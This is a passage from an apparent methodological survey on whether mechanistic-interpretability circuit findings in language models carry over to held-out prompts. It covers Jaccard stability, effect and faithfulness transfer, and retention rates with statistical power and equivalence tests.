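The results were weaker within a task. The method's automatic rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many, typically ten where there were only two or three variants, so the researchers set the number themselves. They concentrated on the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred. The method put all the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits found on those groups were clearly specialised in four of the seven pairs and partly specialised in one more. Circuits found on random splits of the same prompts showed some specialisation in two of the seven, so splitting the data at all could account for part of this success.

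The method had the best chance of working on these seven pairs, because the researchers already knew that the circuits differed. For the other 129 pairs, the circuits it found were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random splits. A clean separation of the prompts also does not show that the model uses different mechanisms for them. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words, but the circuits for the two kinds scored within 3 points of each other on both kinds of prompt.

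On this evidence, sorting prompts into groups is a reasonable way to guess where a finding's scope ends, but researchers would then have to test those guesses. Sorting can't yet define the scope, partly because the paper leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

### Testing whether a head's role carries over

Suppose a researcher says that a head carries the instruction to add. If the head stores that instruction in a reusable form, then copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this with heads that had already passed three easier tests:

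1. Ablating the head damages the model's answers to one type of question more than to others.
2. A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's activity.
3. After ablation, putting back the head's own activity from the same prompt repairs the damage.

The experiments tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five types of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. One of Qwen's heads looked especially promising for clock times. Restoring its activity at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. The head therefore has its effect while the model reads the question, which is where one would expect to find an instruction to add.

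Quirke then took the head's activity on a prompt that asked for a time to be added and copied it into a prompt that asked for a subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, making that answer roughly three times as likely. As a control, he copied in activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the log-probability rose by 1.34. The copied activity was evidently changing the model's general representation of the prompt rather than transferring anything specific to addition.

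He reports eight such cases, each a head or group of heads that passed the three easier tests but failed the fourth. In five, copying the activity had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way. In the other three, the controls moved the answer about as much as the real transfer did.

A negative result like this is only informative if the method could have detected a transfer. To check, Quirke applied a similar intervention to states that should be transferable. He used worked examples to extract a direction that represents a task, then added it to Qwen's activations on prompts that didn't specify what to do. The success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same direction never changed the answer on prompts with an explicit instruction to do the opposite. He also trained three copies of a tiny model to add and subtract. One developed a compact internal state for the choice of operation,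 and changing that state switched the operation in 94% of cases, against 33% for the best random control. The other two didn't develop a strong state like this, so he couldn't use them to test the method.

Neither check matches the main experiment, in which a single head's activity has to override an instruction that is still in the prompt. Other heads can presumably still read that instruction, and they may outweigh the changed head. The failures could therefore mean that the heads carry no reusable instruction, or that changing one head isn't enough to change the model's behavior.

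The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type and fixed templates, and the main results lack complete confidence intervals. Quirke tested only selected attention heads, so the instruction could be in other components or spread over many. A follow-up on two-step sums in Qwen used a direction in the model's overall activations instead of a head. It never produced the intended wrong answer in 32 attempts each way, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. For one of the two forms of sum, however, the intervention barely affected the output in one direction, which makes that half of the test weak evidence.

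In this experiment, the proposed content of the heads' activity does not carry over to other prompts. None of the three easier tests would have detected this, because none of them moves anything between prompts. The heads may still matter beyond the prompts used to find them, since a head could be necessary for every question about clock times and still fail this test.

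## What has to carry over: components, effects or explanations

Quirke's heads show that one part of a finding can carry over to new prompts while another part doesn't. When researchers report that a finding "holds" on new prompts, they can mean any of four things:

- a fresh search on the new prompts selects the same components
- the selected components have the same effects on the new prompts
- the circuit, run on its own, still reproduces the model's behaviour
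- the explanation of what the components do correctly predicts what happens on the new prompts.

A finding can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

### Measuring whether the same components come back

Researchers usually compare two lists of components with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

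J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. In the invented example below, a researcher picks the three heads with the largest effects on the discovery set, then does the same on new prompts.

| Head | Effect on discovery set | Effect on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.52 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 |

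The first search selects A, B and C, and the second selects A, B and D. Two heads are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the index is 2/4, or 0.5. This low value suggests a poor replication, even though no effect changed by more than 0.02 and the two circuits have almost the same total effect on the new prompts. Conversely, if every effect had halved on the new prompts, both searches would have selected the same heads and the index would have been 1.

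The index also depends on how long the lists are. A list of 10 connections and a list of 28 can't score above 0.36, even if the longer list contains all of the shorter one. Two random lists that each include 10% of a model's components score about 0.05, while two that each include 90% score about 0.82.

### Circuits found again on resampled data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "Greater-Than", where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. They found circuits with EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates every connection's effect from gradients instead of ablating connections one by one.

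In the main test, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. Each sample was the same size as the original set but drawn with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They ran the whole circuit search on each sample and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same general distribution and on paraphrased prompts. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

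| What varied | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error | Jaccard index, five shared cases | Circuit error, five shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the last two columns average over only the five model-task combinations that appear in all three rows. An index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The bootstrap results ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on agreement.

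Bootstrap sampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism withstands rewording better than individual connections withstand sampling noise. The results for the base Llama model on indirect object identification cast doubt on that reading. The average error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets, yet a bootstrap sample imitates a fresh draw of the same size and should change a circuit about as much as a new dataset does. Sampling noise is unlikely to produce so large a gap, so the conditions probably differed in some other way too.

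Circuit searches can repeatedly find similar circuits that are not faithful to the full model, and can also find faithful circuits that differ from one another. On subject–verb agreement, searches on new datasets found similar circuits in the base Llama model (a similarity index of 0.80), but those circuits disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts. On Greater-Than, the instruction-tuned model's bootstrap circuits shared only about half of their connections, yet their error stayed close to 21%.

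Part of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts removes most of that variation, leaving a standard error of about 5% of the mean. But even small errors can change which connections make the list if many have effects near the cut-off, as heads C and D do in the example above. Fast estimates add more noise. With a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

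Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. Only one of the eight model-task combinations in their own bootstrap results meets that threshold. They also point out that the index counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by connections that change from sample to sample.

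A fixed bar also doesn't account for chance overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When they repeated a search on the same model, the ten highest-scoring groups of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80. Random lists of matching size scored 0.75 to 0.77, so an index close to the proposed bar was barely better than chance.

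Sheng and Fu also compared an ordinary version of their model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two lists of top ten attention heads had an index of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed them, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

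This experiment compares models, so its figures don't measure how well findings hold on new prompts. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the two models work differently, since heads with the same number need not correspond. But tied scores could inflate the result of a comparison between two sets of prompts in the same way, so Sheng and Fu recommend that papers state their tie-breaking rule and give a random baseline.

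### A shared core under different circuits

If two searches return different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tries to tell these possibilities apart. In its task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and must continue with D. The researchers kept this task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. They took three independent samples for each combination of five Pythia models and five frequency conditions (four bands and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits.

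The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In the four largest models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits that worked equally well. On this evidence, a low Jaccard index doesn't show that the model has changed its mechanism.

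To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memorised pairs after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in those models. In the main experiment, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

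The result is narrow, though. Changing word frequency is a mild change that leaves the prompt's structure intact, whereas the circuits that failed to transfer between task variants were tested under changes in names, sentence structure or the position of the answer. The paper also tested connections between whole components, so the model could still process rare words differently at particular token positions or through particular features.

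The same paper found that many studies score a circuit with every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. Scoring this larger set instead of the selected connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore appear to stay faithful on new prompts because the test includes connections that aren't part of the claimed circuit.

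The search method may explain some of the disagreement with Méloux and colleagues, who used EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. In the larger models, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%. Some of the instability Méloux and colleagues measured may therefore come from EAP-IG, although ACDC's circuits also changed from one search to the next.

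Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a similar core of recurring features for concepts in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, traces which features raised the probe's score on a given prompt. They traced 100 prompts for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness), mainly in Gemma-2 2B. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, though the rest of the circuit varied from prompt to prompt. These features recurred most strongly for toxicity and sentiment and less strongly for reasoning.

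This is weaker evidence for a core than the copying experiment. A feature that is absent from nearly every prompt can't be a good predictor, so choosing the best predictors already favours features that recur. The ratio also doesn't show how often the chosen features appear, because a random feature may be very rare. Palit and colleagues ran ablations to separate features that contribute to the probe's score from those that contribute to the next word. Those ablations don't isolate the recurring features, so they can't show whether the core alone can produce the score.

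### Components that recur on every task

A component can also recur because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models and on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10% of components each time. The task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of those individual circuits. They measured two properties:

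- consistency, the average share of an individual prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit
- specificity, the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other tasks.

They measured the losses on 200 held-out prompts per task. The table gives the results for circuits found with EAP-IG.

| Circuit made of | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
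|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole blocks between them | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent, but ablating a task's own circuit did about as much damage as ablating another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. A claim that such components "perform addition" could pass any number of tests on new addition prompts and still be misleading.

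The neuron results show the opposite pattern. Few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, but ablating those that did sharply reduced performance on most tasks. Indirect object identification was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Recurrence didn't guarantee importance either. On a Boolean logic task, the circuit of whole components was highly consistent, but ablating it did little more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds.

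The consistency figures come from the same 1,000 prompts that defined each task's circuit. With so many prompts, no single one has much influence on the list, so fresh prompts of the same kind would probably give similar figures, though new wordings might not. Li and Subramani also acknowledge that low specificity isn't necessarily a defect, because models may do many tasks with the same general machinery. In that case the components matter as claimed, but it is wrong to describe them as belonging to one task.

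The choice of search method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits of whole components that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For a single task, the circuits from EAP-IG and a second method, RelP, had an index of 0.23. Measuring how new prompts change a circuit therefore requires using the same method on both sets of prompts.

### Comparing effects instead of lists

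Comparing effects directly avoids the need for a cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, estimated how much each of about 79,000 connections in Gemma-2 2B affected its output when adding two numbers. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 kinds of sum. Sun ranked the connections by effect for each kind, then calculated how closely the rankings for different kinds agreed. This rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

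Sun grouped together kinds of sum whose correlation reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4 there was one group. At 0.6 there were about five, divided by whether the first number was longer, the second was longer, or the two were equal or nearly equal in length. As the threshold approached 1, each of the 64 kinds became its own group. Whether the model has one circuit for addition or many therefore depends on how much similarity a researcher requires.

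Rank correlation gives the order of thousands of negligible connections as much weight as the order of the few that matter. It also ignores the size of effects, so it would still be 1 if every effect halved. For a claim about one specific head, it is simpler to compare the head's effect on the new prompts with its original effect and check that the direction is the same.

### When the more faithful circuit does worse

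Faithfulness looks like a more direct test, because it measures what the circuit does instead of what it contains. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits also better reproduces the model's answers on held-out prompts. They ran each of four search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, which produced 1,680 circuits. Four tasks involved pretrained language models whose circuits earlier researchers had studied, and ten involved smaller models built to contain a known mechanism.

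Geng and colleagues used separate prompts to search for circuits, score their faithfulness and test them. They scored faithfulness on 100 validation prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 test prompts, except on Greater-Than, where they measured how often its answer was correct. They compared only circuits of the same size, from the same method and task. The table shows how often the more faithful circuit of a pair did worse on the test, and by how much on average when it did.

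| Search method | Pretrained models: reversals | Average loss | Built models: reversals | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 7.2% | 0.3 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 8.4% | 0.3 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 16.2% | 0.1 points |

Most of these losses were small. On a test of 100 prompts, a loss of one or two points means a different answer on one or two prompts, so sampling noise could account for many of the reversals. Some losses were larger. Geng and colleagues made 15,948 comparisons in the pretrained models, across three ways of replacing the activity outside the circuit. In 1,354 of these, three different faithfulness scores all ranked the worse circuit higher, and in 144 of those the loss was at least 5 points.

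They attribute the reversals to the replacement activity. Substituting activity outside the circuit gives the circuit's own components unfamiliar inputs. One circuit may score higher because it is less disrupted by those inputs, rather than because it is closer to what the model normally does. To test this, they took 100 reversals that appeared on both the validation and test prompts and restored the full model's own activity on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases this corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. But they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, and a search that long might overturn many correct rankings too. The result shows that replacement activity can cause a reversal, but not how often it does.

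The held-out test has the same limitation because it also replaces the activity outside the circuit, always with activity from other prompts. When Geng and colleagues replaced that activity with zeros to score faithfulness, reversals in the pretrained models rose from 18.0% to 41.2% of all pairs. Some of that increase must come from comparing scores made with two different replacements. Neither score measures the circuit neutrally, so anyone claiming that a circuit "stays faithful" needs to state which replacement and score they used.

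### What an explanation has to predict

A component can keep its effect on new prompts even if the researcher has misunderstood what it does. Palit and colleagues found that the most informative feature in their sentiment circuits appeared on 87 of 100 prompts. Its activity was almost the same for positive and negative reviews, so they concluded that it detects the type of text rather than sentiment. More prompts from the same source would have confirmed that the feature recurs, but would not have revealed the mistake of interpreting it as sentiment.

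Another of their features appeared in the circuits for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the circuits for prompts that only required recall. It responded to phrases that offer two options, such as "formal or casual", so it may mark comparisons rather than reasoning. New prompts could test this. A reasoning feature should respond to multi-step questions that contain no comparison, while a comparison feature should respond even to easy comparisons.

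Explanations can also predict how well the model will perform. Addition gives the same answer in either order, but Sun found that Gemma's connections ranked differently when the longer number came first than when it came second. This suggested that the model hadn't learned to treat the two orders alike, and that its accuracy would differ between them. Accuracy did differ, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. The prediction was loose, since it left open which order would be easier, and a model could use different circuits for the two orders and be equally accurate on both.

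Quirke's transfer test rested on a much more specific prediction than a general expectation that the head will "matter" on new prompts. The specific prediction is more informative because it can fail clearly.

### Which criterion suits which claim

The right criterion depends on what the researcher has claimed.

| Claim | What has to carry over | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| "This search finds the same circuit each time" | The selection of components | Jaccard index, compared with chance |
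| "This head raises the score of the right answer" | The head's effect | Direction and size of the effect on new prompts |
| "This circuit is enough to do the task" | The circuit's faithfulness | Agreement with the full model on new prompts, using only the selected connections |
| "This head copies names" | The explanation | Predictions written before the test, including cases where the effect should disappear |

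For most claims about a single component, the appropriate test is whether its effect carries over. A head that drops from tenth to eleventh place in a new search can still work, so requiring the search to select it again is too strict. The Jaccard index is more useful for judging a search method, or a claim that a particular set of connections is *the* circuit for a task. A low index counts against such a claim even if every version of the circuit is faithful, because it means the set isn't unique.

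A claim that a component is specific to one task also has to be tested on other tasks, since new prompts from the same task can't show whether the model uses the component elsewhere. Claims about a component's role need the most evidence. Calling an attention head a "name mover" implies that it has an effect, that the effect depends on names, and that the effect disappears when there is no name to copy. A researcher can check each of these separately. If only the first holds on new prompts, the researcher can still report that the head matters on those prompts, but has to withdraw the label.

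## The retention rate and the statistical power behind it

Once researchers have chosen a criterion that suits their claim, they can test a whole list of findings on held-out prompts and count how many pass. The retention rate is the share that do:

R = findings that meet the criterion on the held-out set / all selected findings

A common criterion for claims about effects is that the effect on the held-out set has the same sign as before and differs significantly from zero. The calculations below use this criterion.

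Effect retention measures size instead:

effect retention = effect on the held-out set / effect on the discovery set

A head whose effect falls from 2.0 on the discovery prompts to 1.5 on held-out prompts has an effect retention of 75%. The ratio can exceed 100%, and it is negative if the effect changes sign. For a list of findings, dividing the average held-out effect by the average discovery effect is safer than averaging the separate ratios, because one finding with a tiny discovery effect can produce a very large ratio.

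### What the retention rate depends on

Suppose a share p of the selected findings are real, meaning that the component has an effect in the claimed direction on the held-out prompts. In the rest, the component has no effect. Let W be the power of the held-out test, the probability that it detects a real effect, and let a be its two-sided significance level, usually 5%.

A real finding passes with probability W. For a false finding, the test gives a significant result with probability a, and half of those results have the same sign as the discovery effect. The expected retention rate is therefore

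R = pW + (1 − p)a/2

With a 5% test, the expected retention rate is 2.5% if every finding on the list is false, and W, the test's power, if every finding is real. At 40% power, a list of entirely real findings will therefore appear to lose most of them.

Solving for p gives an estimate of how many findings were real:

p = (R − a/2) / (W − a/2)

This estimate assumes that the held-out prompts played no part in the selection, that the test's false positive rate is actually a, and that the discovery set gave the right sign for the real findings. The formula also treats every finding as either real or inert, though many components probably have small effects.

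W, the average power across the real findings, is the hardest quantity to supply because it depends on their true effects. Selection inflates the discovery effects, so researchers who use them instead will usually overestimate W and therefore underestimate p.

A low p may also mean either that the findings were sampling errors from the start or that they were true of the discovery prompts but not of the new ones. The formula can't distinguish these causes. To do so, researchers need a second held-out set drawn from the original templates, where only sampling error should lower the rate.

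### The 1,000 components on held-out prompts

In the invented example, the uncorrected 5% test selected about 67 of the 1,000 components. About 18 of those were real, each with a true effect of 0.5 per-prompt standard deviations, so p is 0.265.

Suppose the researcher now measures those 67 on 40 new prompts from the same template. The power to detect an effect of 0.5 is 0.885, so

R = 0.265 × 0.885 + 0.735 × 0.025 = 0.253

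With only 10 new prompts, the power falls to 0.352 and the retention rate R drops from 25% to 11.2%, although the findings are the same. Solving for p gives 27% in both cases if the researcher uses the correct power for each test.

| Selection rule | Held-out prompts | Share real (p) | Power (W) | Retention rate (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test on each component | 10 | 27% | 35% | 11% |
| 5% test on each component | 40 | 27% | 89% | 25% |
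| Bonferroni | 10 | 99% | 35% | 35% |
| Bonferroni | 40 | 99% | 89% | 87% |

These figures treat the standard deviation as known. When the researcher has to estimate it from 10 prompts, the power is nearer 29%.

The Bonferroni list has a retention rate of 87% with 40 held-out prompts, but it contains only about 4 of the 20 real components. R measures a list's accuracy but not its completeness, and a researcher can usually raise R by selecting fewer components. Papers therefore need to report the number of findings selected and the number of candidates.

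The real components on the Bonferroni list had an average effect of about 0.73 on the discovery set and will average 0.5 on new prompts, an effect retention of about 69%. Their true effect was 0.5 throughout, so the whole decline comes from selection, although the 69% alone could be misread as a sign that effects weaken on new prompts. The real components on the uncorrected list keep about 93% of their measured effect, because they needed less luck to pass its lower cut-off. The Bonferroni list therefore has the lower effect retention among its real components, even though it has the higher retention rate.

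The third row of the table shows how much a wrong value for W can distort the estimate. Suppose the researcher takes the Bonferroni list, observes a retention rate of 35% on 10 prompts, and calculates the power from the inflated effect of 0.73. The researcher would get a power of 63% and estimate that only 53% of the findings are real, when the true share is 99%.

R also depends on how strict the held-out test is. If the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction for the 67 held-out tests, the power with 40 prompts falls to about 42% and R falls from 25% to about 11%. The correction removes the one false finding expected to pass without it, but it also removes about eight real ones.

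### How small an effect a test can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test will detect with a stated power, usually 80%. A two-sided 5% test gives a significant result when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.80 standard errors, or

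2.80 × σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts and n is the number of independent prompts. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher needs (2.80/0.2)², or about 196 prompts. Halving the effect to 0.1 takes four times as many, about 785. With 40 prompts the minimum detectable effect is 0.44, just under the 0.5 in the example, and with 10 it is 0.89.

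A held-out set of the same size as the discovery set is often too small. Suppose a component only just reaches significance on the discovery set and its true effect is as large as it appeared. An identical test on new prompts has a 50% chance of detecting it. If selection inflated the apparent effect, the chance is lower.

Low statistical power isn't a problem for every finding. In GPT-2 small, many of the connections that Méloux and colleagues measured had effects of about two standard deviations, large enough to detect with a handful of independent prompts. Researchers can estimate the standard deviation from the discovery set, then calculate the number of prompts needed to detect the smallest effect they care about.

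### Many prompts from a few templates

The formula counts independent prompts, but prompts from the same template often aren't independent. If a head has an unusually large effect on one prompt from a template, it may well have a large effect on the others too. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance in effects that comes from differences between templates.

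With m prompts from each template, the effective number of prompts is

total prompts / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a researcher writes 10 templates, makes 20 prompts from each, and finds a within-template correlation of 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 200 prompts give about as much statistical power as 30 independent ones. The minimum detectable effect rises from 0.20 to 0.51 standard deviations.

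| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective number | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.20 |

Generating more sentences from the same 10 templates hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, however many the researcher makes. Writing more templates helps far more, though it takes more work.

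The correction is needed when the claim covers a larger range of wordings than the 10 templates, because the templates are then a small sample of that range. If the claim covers only those 10 templates, their differences aren't sampling error, and all 200 prompts count as independent observations. A paper that treats 200 prompts as independent and then describes a head's role "in indirect object identification" is making a claim about the task in general with statistics that apply only to its own templates.

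Prompts that share a name, source document or topic can be correlated, just as prompts from the same template can. A simple precaution is to average the effects within each template or document, then test the averages.

### Retained, failed and unresolved

A finding may miss significance on the held-out set only because the test was too weak to detect it. To conclude that the effect is gone, a researcher must choose the smallest effect of interest, δ, in advance and show that the data rule out effects that large or larger.

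An equivalence test does this. The usual version runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out effects above δ and one to rule out effects below −δ. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. When the original claim specified a direction, the researcher needs only the side that the claim concerns. Each finding then gets one of three verdicts:

- **retained**, if the effect is significant in the claimed direction
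- **failed**, if the 90% interval lies entirely below δ in that direction
- **unresolved**, if neither is true.

A very precise test can satisfy the first two conditions at once by showing that the effect exists but is smaller than δ. If the original claim was that the component matters, that claim has failed.

The table shows these verdicts for the 67 components that the uncorrected test selected. We set δ at 0.25, half the true effect of the real components. Because of rounding, one row doesn't add up to 67.

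| Held-out prompts | Retained | Failed | Unresolved | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 49 | 11% |
| 40 | 17 | 23 | 27 | 25% |
| 200 | 19 | 48 | 0 | 28% |

The researcher learns little about most of the listed findings from 10 prompts, so it would be wrong to report that 89% of them "failed to replicate". With 200 prompts, the test settles nearly every case, and R is close to the share of findings that are real.

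Showing that an effect is absent can take more prompts than you would plan for when trying to detect one. With 40 prompts, the 90% interval is about 0.52 wide, which is too wide to fit between −0.25 and 0.25, so the two-sided equivalence test can't succeed whatever the data. About 137 prompts would give the test an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero.

*What Would Falsify It?* applies a similar rule to claims about how models explain their answers. If an intervention fails its control, the paper concludes only that the claim is "not established", because the effect might run through a part of the model that nobody tested. It also warns that finding no effect on the model's written output doesn't show equivalence. When a model always writes its most probable token, an intervention can change the probabilities considerably without changing the text. Equivalence tests therefore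 need a continuous score, such as a logit difference.

### Five selected findings and 259 patients

A medical example shows how the three verdicts matter in practice. *Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) introduces a method for finding patient characteristics that change how well a treatment works. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the data and favours characteristics that are selected consistently. One of the paper's datasets covers 862 patients from a trial of panitumumab, an antibody given with chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. The aim was to find which of 30 characteristics changed the treatment's effect on the chance of surviving a year without the disease progressing.

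They searched the data from 603 patients, selected five characteristics, and tested those on the remaining 259. Each effect in the table is the change in the treatment's benefit per unit of the characteristic, so only the two mutations are on the same scale. On that scale, 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Characteristic | Held-out effect | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
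| Platelet count | −0.0014 | −0.0024 to −0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| Age | +0.0075 | −0.0035 to 0.0185 | 0.0157 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase (a blood enzyme) | −0.0001 | −0.0003 to 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| Mutation in KRAS exon 2 | −0.12 | −0.36 to 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Mutation in KRAS exon 4 | +0.07 | −0.40 to 0.55 | 0.68 |

Only platelet count passed, so the retention rate was 1 in 5. But Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi describe the held-out analysis as "not powered to adjudicate these selections in either direction". The KRAS result supports them, because it was not significant even though doctors already know that KRAS mutations predict resistance to this kind of drug. Counting every non-significant result as a failure would have meant rejecting the best-established finding on the list.

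A simple regression on the discovery patients estimated the effect of the exon 2 mutation at −0.17. The held-out estimate of −0.12 is 70% of that. If the true effect were −0.17, the held-out test would have had about a 28% chance of detecting it, and 80% power would have required about 1,070 patients. The held-out interval includes both −0.17 and zero, so the finding is unresolved.

The paper also gives a weaker reason for the same conclusion: each of the four non-significant estimates is less than half its minimum detectable effect. This adds little to knowing that they weren't significant. An estimate divided by its minimum detectable effect is just the test statistic divided by 2.80, so this ratio is below 0.7 for every non-significant result. A more informative comparison uses an effect size from outside the held-out data, such as the −0.17 above, or the smallest effect that would change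 a treatment decision.

In the second dataset, on smoking in pregnancy and birthweight, the held-out sample was much larger, with 1,393 births. The method selected two characteristics, the mother's age and whether the baby was her first, and both passed. Their effects were larger in the held-out sample than in a regression on the discovery data, with effect retentions of about 152% and 137%. Both held-out intervals include the discovery estimates, though, so the increases may be noise. Effect retention is a ratio of two noisy estimates, so it needs an interval too.

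### What to divide by

Pooling the two medical datasets gives a retention rate of 3 in 7, or 43%. Counting only findings that clearly held or clearly failed would raise the rate further, because the four non-significant findings did neither and would be excluded. The choice of denominator can change a rate more than the choice of prompts does. The rates below all come from the invented example and use the same 40 held-out prompts.

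| Denominator | Findings | Retained | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected components | 67 | 17 | 25% |
| Only those with a clear verdict | 40 | 17 | 42% |
| Only the ten largest discovery effects | 10 | 8 | 80% |

In this case, leaving out the unresolved findings makes the list look better than it is. The test retains most of the real components but leaves about half of the inert ones unresolved, so dropping the unresolved cases mostly removes false findings. The safest denominator is every finding the researcher selected, with the three verdicts reported separately.

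Reporting the retention rate for only the ten largest effects is legitimate if the researcher decided beforehand to test only those, but misleading if the paper describes all 67 components.

Some findings can't be tested on some prompts. For example, a feature that never becomes active on the held-out set has no effect there to measure. The missing effect is a failure if the claim covers those prompts, but the finding is unresolved if the claim is only about what the feature does when active.

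Similar choices affect rates calculated over prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether internal activity from a prompt that asks for a star rating could flip the model's verdict on a prompt that asks for a label. It included only pairs where the first prompt produced a rating above 4 and the second didn't already produce the positive label. That left eight pairs for one combination of model and task. The resulting rate might not hold when the model gives a lower rating.

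### The uncertainty in the rate itself

A retention rate is a proportion, usually of a small number of findings. If 3 of 12 findings survive, the rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 53%. These limits come from the Wilson formula, which works better for small samples than the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors:

(R + z²/2n ± z√(R(1 − R)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of findings and z is 1.96. At a retention rate of 25%, a researcher would need about 70 findings to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 290 to estimate it to within 5. Adding held-out prompts makes the verdict on each finding more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of findings needed.

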